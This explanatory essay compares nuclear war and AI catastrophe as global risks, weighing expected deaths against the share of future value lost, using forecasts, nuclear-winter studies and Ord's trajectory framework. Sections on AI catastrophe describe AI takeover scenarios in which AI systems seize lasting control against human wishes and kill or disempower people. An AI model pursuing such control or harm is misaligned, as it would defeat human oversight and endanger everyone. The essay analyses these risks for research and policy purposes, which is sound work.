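# Comparing nuclear war and AI catastrophe by lives lost and by future value lost

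## Why is it hard to compare a nuclear war with an AI catastrophe?

Nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are two of the main dangers in research on global catastrophes. A war between the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals could kill a large part of humanity. The danger from AI is mostly in the future, when systems more capable than people might escape human control or give a small group control over everyone else. Governments and charitable funders have limited money and attention for such dangers, so they need a way to compare them.

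Some measures could reduce the risk of both nuclear war and AI catastrophe. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley list steps that the US government could take against nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. One is a commitment to keep AI systems out of nuclear command, control and communications, the network through which leaders receive warnings and order launches. This would mainly lower the chance that a faulty system helps start a war, but it might also slightly lower the chance that AI systems with goals of their own gain control of nuclear weapons. To value the commitment, a government has to measure both benefits in the same unit and add them.

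A nuclear war and an AI catastrophe are hard to compare because they would be bad in different ways. Shulman and Thornley give two reasons for fearing either one: it could kill billions of people, and it could cause human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. A large nuclear war would almost certainly cause mass deaths, but it is doubtful that it would destroy the whole future. With an AI catastrophe, the loss of the future could be the near certainty and the mass deaths the doubtful part.

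### Parfit's three outcomes

Most discussions of the problem go back to a thought experiment in moral philosophy. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compared three outcomes:

1. peace;
2. a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population;
3. a nuclear war that kills 100%.

Parfit expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. His own view was that the difference between killing 99% and killing everyone is "very much greater". The argument is about time. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so extinction could cut off nearly all of the history that people might otherwise have. If that whole history were a day, the part so far would fill a fraction of a second. (Five thousand years out of a billion comes to about 0.4 seconds.)

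In Parfit's account, two very different groups would agree that extinction is far worse than the deaths of 99% of people. Classical utilitarians want the greatest sum of happiness, and extinction would prevent almost all the happiness there could be. They hold a form of the total view, on which an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, including that of people who would otherwise never exist. The other group sees little value in the mere sum and cares about science, art and moral progress, whose highest achievements would come in future centuries. The argument is much weaker on a person-affecting view, on which what matters is how people fare who exist or will exist anyway. On that view, preventing new lives is no loss in itself, and the last 1% of deaths is about as bad as any other 1%.

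The ranking depends on whether the survivors rebuild, as well as on ethics. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, object that Parfit assumes a quick return to the old path with no long-term loss. They think this often would not happen, in which case a war that kills 99% of people could be about as bad as extinction. The objection is a good one, although with a billion years available, Parfit only needs recovery to be likely, not quick.

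The survivors' chance of recovery determines whether more expected value is lost between peace and a war that kills 99% of people, or between that war and extinction. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose the future is worth 1 after peace and 0 after extinction, and is long enough that today's deaths make little difference to the total. Suppose also that the survivors of the 99% war have a probability *q* of recovering everything and otherwise achieve nothing of value. The expected value after the war is then *q*. Going from peace to the 99% war loses 1 − *q*, and going from the 99% war to extinction loses *q*, so the second loss is larger only if *q* is more than one half. It is nine times as large if *q* is 0.9.

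Economists do not assume that *q* is high. Alexandrie and Eden (2023) examined the same assumption for population size, leaving technology aside, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective*. Of the three standard models they considered, only the Malthusian one, in which natural resources limit population size, clearly implies that the population would return to its old path.

The length of the future is also uncertain. The planet will stay habitable for a billion years, but people may not last nearly that long. *High risk, low reward*, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, argues that if the risk of extinction stays high century after century, the expected future is fairly short and protecting it is worth much less. Anyone who thinks that today's risk is high and the future is still enormously valuable has to believe that humanity is living through a "time of perils",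 a period in which a civilisation can destroy itself and is not yet safe from doing so, and that the risk will later fall to a very low level.

Parfit was right about what most people think. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of the three outcomes to members of the public, with 80% killed instead of 99% so that recovery would seem more plausible. Most participants ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst, and the researchers asked only those people which of the two differences was greater. Of these, 23% in the British sample and 19% in the American one chose the difference between 80% and 100%. Reminding participants to consider the long-term consequences raised the British figure to 50%, and describing a very long and very happy future for the survivors' descendants raised it to 77%. It seems many people had not been thinking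 about the future. But half of those who got only the reminder still thought the first 80% of deaths mattered more, which looks like a real difference in values or expectations.

Newer surveys suggest that expected value arguments do not easily persuade people. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 66% to 70% of American and Chinese participants thought extinction within the next century would be bad. Americans still ranked preventing it below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order. A 10 to 15 minute training session in expected value reasoning did not change how highly people prioritised preventing extinction.

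### Where the two catastrophes fall

Both of Parfit's catastrophes were nuclear wars. Most researchers now think a nuclear war would probably kill very many people but leave some survivors. The explosions would kill people in the target countries, and many more people elsewhere could starve in a nuclear winter, when soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and causes years of cold and crop failure. The result could be civilisational collapse, in which some people survive but most industry, trade and government across the world is lost. Baum and Barrett suggest that humanity might then die out, live on in a diminished state until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, or recover, meaning regain roughly today's level of technology.

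The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates Shulman and Thornley report, puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 5% and the chance that nuclear war destroys humanity's long-term potential at about 1 in 1,000. By those figures, roughly one full-scale nuclear war in fifty would destroy that potential.

An AI catastrophe has no single typical outcome. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes. They might kill everyone, or they might keep people alive without any say in what happens. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, compares the second outcome with the way humans have conserved giant pandas.

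Humans could also stay in charge and use AI to make their own rule permanent. This would be a case of lock-in, a state in which values, institutions or a distribution of power become practically permanent. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) imagines such a dictatorship, in which only the inner circle knows that the regime can never fall and everyone else still hopes to overthrow it. Such a regime could begin with few deaths, and most of its subjects might never learn how much they had lost.

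People weighed mass death against lasting domination before they worried about AI. In 1958 the philosophers Sidney Hook and Bertrand Russell argued over whether it would be "better red than dead", meaning better to let the other side win the Cold War than have a nuclear war end humanity. McMahan (1986) thought the slogan was too narrow a basis for judging nuclear deterrence, above all because it leaves out what a nuclear war would do to future generations. The slogan also leaves out what domination would do to future generations if AI can make it last.

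Researchers call the worst outcomes of both nuclear war and AI existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of the value the future could have had. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition in 2002, describing an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* presents this definition alongside his later one.

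An existential catastrophe does not require extinction. Greaves's examples include a nuclear war after which a small population lives at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns, and a permanent world dictatorship under which most future people live badly. Extinction is also not always an existential catastrophe, although most definitions list it because it would normally destroy the future's value. Humanity will die out eventually, and if it lasted as long as physics allows, its end would not be an existential catastrophe. *Homo sapiens* might also evolve into another species, or be replaced by other beings with equally good lives. Greaves allows that even AI systems without feelings could replace humanity and then create large numbers of other beings who live well.

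A nuclear war that killed everyone would leave no successors, but AI systems that killed everyone would remain. The loss of future value would then depend on what those systems did next and on whether their own lives had value, if they had any experiences. Someone who cares specifically about human beings will give little weight to the possibility that AI successors could preserve some of that value.

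A nuclear war or an AI catastrophe could also cause a smaller lasting loss, such as a world order that is slightly less free forever. This would be a trajectory change, meaning a lasting change in how good the future is, given that no existential catastrophe happens. Counting only existential catastrophes would miss it.

### Adding the benefits

The arithmetic for adding benefits is short. Suppose that several catastrophes are possible and that at most one of them happens. Catastrophe *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and leaves the world with value *V*ᵢ, against *V*₀ if there is no catastrophe. Alexandrie and Eden write the expected value as:

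Expected value = (1 − Σ *p*ᵢ) × *V*₀ + Σ *p*ᵢ × *V*ᵢ

This is the same as *V*₀ minus the sum of each probability times the loss from that catastrophe, where the loss is *V*₀ − *V*ᵢ. If a measure lowers each probability by Δ*p*ᵢ and changes nothing else, its benefit is:

**Benefit = Σ Δ*p*ᵢ × Lossᵢ**

With two risks, the formula is the fall in the probability of nuclear war times the loss from a nuclear war, plus the fall in the probability of an AI catastrophe times the loss from an AI catastrophe. It leaves out any effect a policy has on how bad a catastrophe would be, or on how good the world would be without one. It also gives no complete rule for choosing among policies. Martin and Pindyck (2015) point out that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily avert all of them, even if averting each one would be worth its cost when considered alone.

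Comparing two actions against the same catastrophe does not require knowing how large the loss would be. Baum and Barrett calculate an action's cost-effectiveness as the reduction in the probability of a global catastrophe, times its severity, divided by the action's cost. The severity cancels out when they compare one action with another, though they note that this treats all global catastrophes as equally severe. The severity does not cancel out in a comparison of a nuclear war with an AI catastrophe, and the answer depends on whether the loss is measured in lives or in future value.

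A nuclear war and an AI catastrophe can be compared by lives lost, meaning the deaths of people alive when the catastrophe happens, or by expected future value lost. President Kennedy apparently gave weight to future value. According to an account that Baum and Barrett repeat, he told a friend during the Cuban missile crisis that such decisions would be easy if it weren't for the people who had not lived yet. Baum and Barrett reasonably reply that the decision would have been very hard even if he had ignored future generations.

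The two units can rank the same events quite differently:

| Event | Deaths among people alive at the time | Loss of future value |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war, then recovery | Very many | Possibly small |
| Nuclear war, no recovery | Very many | Most of it |
| AI takeover that kills everyone | Everyone | All of it, unless what the AI systems do next has value |
| AI takeover that leaves people alive | Possibly few | Possibly most of it |
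| Permanent dictatorship with the help of AI | Possibly few | Anything from little to more than all of it |

A loss can exceed all of the future's value if the future that follows is worse than no future at all. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that a society under a permanent dictator could be anything from extremely bad to extremely good, depending on what the dictator wanted.

Counting future lives as well as present ones would still leave out how well people live. Alexandrie and Eden use two scales, one for current lives and one for all current and future lives. Both run from 0 for near-term extinction to 1 for no catastrophe. They work well enough for nuclear war, where the main question is how many people there will be. But a dictatorship that kept the population at its full size for a million years would score 1 on both scales, however miserable its subjects were. A unit that covers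 the AI cases has to include quality of life. The share of future value lost, or *L*, is meant to do this. It is the fraction of the future's expected value that an event destroys, with near-term extinction set at 1.

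## How do the two compare if the unit is lives lost?

Measured in lives lost, the size of a risk is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. The figures for nuclear war and AI need to cover the same period, and many published forecasts run to 2100. The count includes only people alive when the catastrophe happens, and about 8 billion people are alive today.

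### The chance of a nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so forecasters have almost no track record to extrapolate from. They look at near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis, build statistical models, or rely on judgement. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear specialists. In it, 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, estimated how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median estimate was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, or roughly 0.25% and 0.05% a year.

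Williams and colleagues also list older surveys, including a 2005 poll of 79 security specialists by US Senator Richard Lugar's office. Shulman and Thornley collect several more estimates. Luisa Rodriguez combined the views of experts and superforecasters on the chance of a war between the United States and Russia, and Martin Hellman estimated the chance that a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis would start such a war. Toby Ord's estimate of a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war over a hundred years comes to about 0.05% a year.

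| Estimate | What it counts | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lugar survey, 2005 | Any nuclear attack | 2.2% |
| Rodriguez, 2019 | US–Russia nuclear war | 0.38% |
| Hellman, 2008 | US–Russia war after a Cuba-like crisis | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | At least 10 million deaths | about 0.25% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | At least 10 million deaths | about 0.05% |
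| Ord, 2020 | Full-scale nuclear war | about 0.05% |

The highest figure is more than forty times the lowest single estimate, but much of that gap exists because the estimates count different events. A single bomb, for example, would have met the Lugar survey's definition. The plausible range for a war between the United States and Russia is narrower. If the yearly risk stays constant, 0.05% a year adds up to about 4% by 2100, and 0.38% a year to about 25%. Shulman and Thornley estimate the risk at around 3% over a century, and they think it would be reckless to assume less than 1%.

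Multiplying the 5% from the 2024 survey by the death toll of a US–Russia war would be a mistake, because many of the wars the surveyed experts had in mind would be far smaller. They thought Russia and NATO were the most likely pair to cause a catastrophe, but they spread the risk fairly evenly across five conflicts, including those between India and Pakistan and between Israel and Iran.

### Deaths from blast and from famine

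Shulman and Thornley assume that a full-scale nuclear war would kill at least 5 billion people. They rely partly on Xia and colleagues (2022), who linked models of the climate, crops and fisheries. In those models, the soot lasts for years because it rises into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. After the largest war modelled, calories from the main crops fall by about 90% within three to four years.

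| War | Weapons | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed by the explosions | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, small weapons | 100 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger weapons | 500 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia | 4,400 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest war, famine threatens about fifteen times as many people as the explosions kill, so most of the high estimate depends on the cooling and how people respond to it.

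The famine figures assume that countries stop trading food and that half of the grain now fed to animals goes to people instead. They also assume that each country shares out its food so that as many people as possible get just enough to live on, and the rest starve. These assumptions are optimistic about sharing within countries but pessimistic about trade between them. If people ate all the crops that now go to livestock, wasted nothing and shared food across the world, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot, though not with 150 million. The figure of 2.5 billion people without food in the middle row therefore depends partly on assumptions about politics.

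Researchers also dispute the physics. Shulman and Thornley cite Reisner and colleagues (2018) and Seitz (2011) as doubters who expect less severe effects. Reisner's group thinks that burning cities would produce less soot and spread it less widely. Some participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament suspected that advocacy had influenced the research, since many nuclear winter researchers have also campaigned for arms control, but they could not tell whether the research had led to the advocacy or the advocacy to the research.

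The US Congress requested an independent review, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee ran no models of its own and did not endorse a death toll. It found that uncertainty grows at every step from the explosion to the harvest, and that fires and their smoke are among the most uncertain steps. Researchers do not know how much of a modern city would burn, how rubble burns, or how quickly rain would remove the soot. They also cannot predict well how high the smoke would rise, which matters greatly because particles stay in the stratosphere for years but fall out of the lower air within days or weeks.

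The review also gives a reason to expect smaller wars than the worst one in the table. Some earlier studies assumed that countries would fire their entire arsenals, but the committee thought they would more likely fire about half. Its own large scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half the 4,400 in Xia and colleagues' large scenario. At the launch, according to the Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the Academies urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. The committee's complaint was that there had been too little modelling and too little testing of the models, but none of this refutes nuclear winter.

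Research on other causes of death has not changed the estimated death toll much. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia over about a century, far fewer than a famine would cause. Radioactive fallout could cause more deaths, but it was outside the National Academies' remit.

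A full-scale war could therefore kill anywhere from a few hundred million people, if the cooling is mild, to more than 5 billion. Rodriguez estimates 5.5 billion famine deaths in expectation from a US–Russia exchange, which is near the top of that range. Shulman considers severe cooling less likely than Rodriguez does, expects fewer warheads, and has more faith in emergency measures, but he and Thornley still estimate deaths in the billions.

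### The chance of an AI catastrophe

Older estimates for AI mostly concern existential catastrophe, which need not involve mass death. Ord put the risk at 10% over a century, based on a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that such AI would then lead to an existential catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley also cite Joseph Carlsmith, who put the risk above 10% before 2070, and a 2022 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or permanent, severe loss of human control.

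The newest forecasts are directly about deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public from May and June 2026. It defined a catastrophe as an event that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which today would mean about 800 million deaths. The experts gave separate answers for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid scenario, in which AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

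| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The same experts put the chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause at 15% by 2100 if progress is rapid. The median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and prompt protective rules.

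Some alarming figures from 2026 don't belong in this comparison because they use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. In the study *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), they saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 from 18 of them. But the study counts any event that causes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a cyberattack that killed nobody would count if its losses were large enough.

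### Deaths in an AI takeover

Hardly anyone has tried to estimate how many people an AI takeover would kill on average. Ryan Greenblatt did in 2025, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all living people in expectation, and have about a 25% chance of killing everyone.

Greenblatt thinks AI systems with all the power and no reason to keep humans alive would kill everyone, probably as a side effect of expanding industry across the planet. But sparing humans would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach, so even a slight motive to spare people might be enough. The systems might care a little about humans, or they might trade with others who do, such as aliens they meet later. Greenblatt puts the chance that a slight motive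 exists at about 85%, and the chance that it exists and is enough at about 70%.

Greenblatt then adds up three causes of death:

- **Industrial expansion** has about a 15% chance of killing everyone, and kills about 30% of people in expectation.
- **A wish to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing them,** adds about a 4% chance of extinction.
- **The takeover itself** kills about 25% of people in expectation, with a 5% chance of extinction, if the expansion has not already killed everyone. Killing many people might make a takeover easier, and failed attempts could also be deadly.

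Together these give the 25% chance of extinction, which contributes a quarter of the population to expected deaths. In the other 75% of cases about 35% of people die, which adds roughly another quarter and brings the expected total to about half.

These numbers are guesses from what Greenblatt calls low-effort notes. The most important one is the 85%. One commenter accepted the structure of the argument but gave only a 10% to 15% chance that AI systems would care even a little, which would make extinction the likely result of a takeover.

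Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, objects that an AI takeover is unlikely to have a middling death toll, because humans facing boiling oceans would fight back and either win early or lose completely. Levin compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Levin estimates that a takeover would kill 89% of people in expectation. This is a good objection to imagining that half of humanity dies, but Greenblatt's 50% is an average that already includes a large chance of extinction. The two estimates differ by less than a factor of two, while the possible death tolls of a nuclear war differ by a factor of about fourteen.

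### What forecasters said about both risks

The best direct comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams, tried to persuade each other and revised their numbers. Nobody can check forecasts for 2100 for decades, so the organisers also rewarded participants for correctly predicting what the others would say.

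In these forecasts, a catastrophe is the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people remain. The Forecasting Research Institute published the nuclear forecasts, and Hadshar wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute. The last column below shows the chance of a catastrophe divided by the chance of extinction.

| Forecasters | Risk by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
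|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 54 to 1 |
| Superforecasters | AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 5.6 to 1 |
| Domain experts | Nuclear weapons | 8% | 0.55% | 15 to 1 |
| Domain experts | AI | 12% | 3% | 4 to 1 |

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as one from AI, but extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. Their median forecasts imply that about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 would end in extinction, compared with more than one AI catastrophe in six. Because these are ratios of medians, no single forecaster may have held them. The experts thought AI more likely than nuclear weapons to cause either outcome. Participants who doubted that nuclear war could cause extinction pointed out that the bombs would fall mostly in the Northern Hemisphere, and that some people live on remote islands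 or in the Arctic.

The expert rows are less comparable than they look because the nuclear figures come from 13 nuclear specialists and the AI figures from about 30 AI specialists. People who choose to work on a danger may rate it higher than others do. The superforecasters' figures are easier to compare because the same people judged both risks, but they underestimated AI progress. They stopped updating their forecasts in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. The Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a machine-written page, reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that then happened, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

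The superforecasters' figures for AI were low partly because they doubted whether advanced AI would arrive. Those who replied to a follow-up survey had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, but they raised it to 1% when asked to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. The experts' figure rose from 2% to 6% under the same assumption. However, the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower risks. Among the AI experts, the top fifth by that measure put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.24%, though this group had only five members.

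The institute has since asked about both risks again, but never with the same people and definitions. The 2026 survey keeps the AI threshold at the deaths of 10% of humanity. Its forecast if AI progresses rapidly is a 10% chance by 2100, close to the AI experts' 12% in 2022. The 2024 nuclear survey uses a threshold of 10 million deaths, about one eightieth as many, so its 5% forecast is not an update to the tournament's nuclear forecast.

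### Putting a price on the lives

Governments use the value of a statistical life to value small reductions in the risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their own risk of dying by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Shulman and Thornley argue that applying this kind of ordinary cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes would justify spending far more on preventing them than governments do now, even if future generations count for nothing.

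One calculation starts from Ord's estimates for the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Treating these risks as independent gives at least a 17% chance of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people or more, or about 1.85% per decade. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, so such a catastrophe would kill at least 5/9 of them, and the calculation multiplies the risk by that fraction. After allowing for other causes of death, it gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, which is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

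Suppose a programme lowers the chance of such a catastrophe over a decade by 0.1 percentage points. Multiplying that reduction by 5/9 and by 340 million Americans gives about 190,000 expected deaths prevented. At $10 million per death prevented, the programme would be worth up to $1.9 trillion to the United States alone.

The calculation makes three assumptions that weaken it as a comparison of the two risks. It assumes that every AI existential catastrophe kills at least 5 billion people, although a takeover might spare most of them, and that every full-scale nuclear war causes a severe nuclear winter. It also assumes that everyone in the world faces the same risk. Americans would be in more danger than most people in a nuclear war, because their cities are targets and their farms lie in latitudes where the cooling would be severe. A US government that counted only American lives should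 therefore give nuclear war more weight than one that counted lives worldwide.

Gregory Lewis's *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018) counts years of life instead of lives. It estimates what preventing extinction is worth to someone who sees no loss in people never being born. The 7.6 billion people then alive had an average of 32.5 years left each, so extinction would have taken about 247 billion years of life from them. Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, or 0.01% a year, and supposed that spending $1 billion a year would cut that risk by a hundredth. Those figures give a cost of about $4,000 per year of life saved. When Lewis used ranges for the inputs instead of single numbers, the mean was $9,200, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. That is worse value than the best global health programmes but better than much healthcare spending in rich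 countries.

The result depends heavily on the assumed risk and on how far money can reduce it. In a reply, one reader assumed a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within 50 years, and that spending $1 billion in total would lower it to 9.9%. This gives $125 per life saved, far cheaper than the $3,000 to $7,000 or more the reader quoted for a leading malaria charity.

Lewis did not separate AI from nuclear war. Counting only extinction undervalues work on nuclear war. Another reader pointed out that measures against extinction usually prevent smaller catastrophes too, and that these are much more likely. Even if every catastrophe short of extinction killed only 10% of people, those catastrophes would account for about 84% of the expected nuclear deaths in the tournament superforecasters' estimates, but only about 32% of the expected AI deaths.

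### Probability times deaths

The low and high cases below run to 2100 and assume a population of 8 billion. The low nuclear case uses Ord's yearly rate and assumes almost no cooling, so only the explosions kill people. The high nuclear case uses Rodriguez's rate and a death toll of 5 billion. The AI cases use the 2026 expert forecasts for slow and rapid progress. In the low case, an AI catastrophe kills 10% of people, the minimum to count as a catastrophe, and in the high case it kills everyone.

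| Case | Probability by 2100 | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war, low | 4% | 360 million | 14 million |
| Nuclear war, high | 25% | 5 billion | 1.25 billion |
| AI catastrophe, low | 2% | 800 million | 16 million |
| AI catastrophe, high | 10% | 8 billion | 800 million |

The two ranges overlap almost completely, so which risk has the higher expected death toll depends on which of these inputs one chooses. Ord's century-long estimates give a middle case. If his 10% for AI is the chance of a takeover, and a takeover kills half of humanity, as Greenblatt guesses, the expected toll is 400 million. His 5% for nuclear war gives an expected toll of 250 million if the war kills 5 billion people, but only 18 million if the cooling is mild.

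The tournament forecasts make it possible to find the point where the ranking changes. Let *C* be the chance of a catastrophe, *E* the chance of extinction, and *f* the average share of people killed in a catastrophe that stops short of extinction. Then:

**Expected share of humanity killed = (*C* − *E*) × *f* + *E***

If *f* is the same for both risks, the superforecasters' numbers make nuclear war the greater risk unless *f* is below about 14%. Since *f* cannot be less than 10%, and severe nuclear winter would push it far above 14%, nuclear war mostly comes out as the greater risk on these forecasts. With the experts' numbers, AI is the greater risk for every shared value of *f*. Nuclear war would be greater only if *f* were much higher for nuclear war than for AI, for example if nuclear catastrophes killed more than 45% of people on average while AI catastrophes short of extinction killed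 only 10%.

The severity of the famine affects the nuclear estimate most. It changes the death toll about fourteenfold, while the yearly probabilities used here differ about eightfold. For AI, the speed of progress changes the probability fivefold, and the chance that a catastrophe kills everyone matters at least as much.

The time horizon can also change the ranking. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 a 0.5% chance and an AI catastrophe 0.01%, while experts gave them 1% and 0.35%. The 2026 experts gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a 1% chance if progress is rapid, which equals the 2022 experts' nuclear forecast. The time horizon matters most to someone who counts only people alive today, because many of them will have died of other causes before a catastrophe late in the century.

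## How can a loss of future value be measured?

Measuring what a catastrophe destroys beyond the lives it takes requires a way to value a whole future and a way to work out how much of that value the catastrophe would remove.

### The future as a curve

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Toby Ord draws the future as a curve on a graph. Time runs along the bottom, and the height of the curve is the value of humanity at each moment, in units of value per year. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future. It equals the average value per year (*v̄*) multiplied by the number of years that humanity lasts (*τ*):

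**V = v̄ × τ**

An event that changes history produces a different curve. The event's effect is the area between the old curve and the new one, counted as positive where the new curve is higher and negative where it is lower.

For a classical utilitarian, the height of the curve at a given time is the happiness in the world minus the suffering. People with other ethical views can include equality, knowledge or the environment. Ord assumes only that value can be added up and that each part of it belongs to a particular time. The total view meets both conditions, and so do some person-affecting views. A view based on the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives does not, because each century's contribution then depends on all the others. The graph also leaves out any part of morality that isn't about value, such as rules that nobody may ever break.

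Economists usually discount future benefits, counting them for less the later they come, but Ord does not. One common reason for discounting is that people in the future will probably be richer and so get less from each extra dollar. This doesn't apply to the curve, which measures value directly rather than money. Ord also rejects the idea that wellbeing matters less just because it comes later. The chance that humanity dies out early is a better reason to give distant centuries less weight, and Ord would account for it by assigning probabilities to different curves.

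### Four simple changes

Nobody knows what the curve looks like, so it may seem hopeless to work out the area between two of them. Ord gets around this by studying four simple changes whose value depends on only a few features of the curve:

- An advancement moves the whole future curve earlier.
- A speed-up makes everything happen faster from now on.
- A gain raises the curve by the same amount at every moment.
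- An enhancement raises it by the same percentage at every moment.

Suppose humanity will last another million years, and its value is 1 unit a year today, 10 units a year on average and 12 units a year at the end. The whole future is then worth 10 million units.

| Change | Example | Value added (units) | Share of the future's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Progress moves one year ahead | 11 | 0.0001% |
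| Speed-up | Progress is 1% faster from now on | about 19,800 | 0.2% |
| Gain | Every year is better by 0.01 units | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Enhancement | Every year is better by 1% | 100,000 | 1% |

The advancement adds very little because it only replaces one year at today's level with one more year at the final level (12 − 1 = 11). This would be true even if humanity lasted a billion years. With the speed-up, humanity gets through its expected history about 9,900 years early and spends the remaining time at 12 units a year instead of the average of 10. The gain adds only a tenth as much as the 1% enhancement because it is 1% of today's value, and the average future year is ten times as good as this one.

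These figures assume that progress does not affect when humanity ends, as would be true if the Sun burning out caused the end. If a dangerous technology ends humanity instead, faster progress could bring the end closer. In Ord's simplest model of this, the advancement loses 1 unit and the speed-up loses about 99,000.

A change also has to be one that would not have happened later anyway. Ord thinks many proposed improvements fail this test. Farming, for example, began independently in at least five parts of the world, so the people who invented it first probably caused an advancement rather than a permanent speed-up. Improving humanity's values shortly before they are locked in is more likely to pass, because nobody could make the same improvement afterwards.

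Each change has an opposite, and the opposites are more useful for thinking about catastrophes. A nuclear war followed by full recovery would mostly be a delay, the opposite of an advancement. Suppose the war causes 1,000 years with no value, and history then continues from where it stopped, with the same end date as before. Humanity loses what would have been its last 1,000 years, worth 12 units each, for a total of 12,000 units, or 0.12% of the future's value. A permanent dictatorship that made every year 30% less valuable would reduce the future's value by 3 million units, even if nobody died when it took power.

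Ord treats a reduction in extinction risk like an enhancement. If a policy raises humanity's chance of surviving the near future from 80% to 81%, it multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, or 1.0125. That is as good as making every future year 1.25% better. It is also easier to be sure that the benefit of reducing the risk lasts, because extinction is permanent.

Ord's formulas for advancements and speed-ups are approximations that work only for small changes, so they don't apply to a global catastrophe. Ord also leaves a full treatment of uncertainty for later work. The basic method of comparing areas still applies, but one has to compare the expected value of the future with and without the catastrophe.

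### The share of future value lost

The share of future value lost, *L*, makes that comparison:

**L = 1 − (expected value of the future after the event ÷ expected value of the future without it)**

If the future is worth 100 without the event and 80 after it, *L* is 0.2. Extinction leaves 0, so *L* is 1. *L* is greater than 1 if the event leaves a future worse than nothing. If that future had an expected value of −50, *L* would be 1.5. *L* is negative if the event improves the future. A small nuclear exchange that frightened governments into lasting disarmament might do that, despite the deaths it caused.

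The formula needs a zero point, which here is human extinction. Greaves uses the same benchmark, defining the value of humanity's future as what the world would lose if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. An AI takeover that killed everyone could still have an *L* below 1 if what the AI systems did next had value.

*L* makes sense only if the expected future is better than extinction. Greaves notes that some people doubt this, because they weigh suffering much more heavily than happiness or because of how humans treat other animals. On their view, the expected value without the event is negative, and dividing by it would make a worse future look like an improvement.

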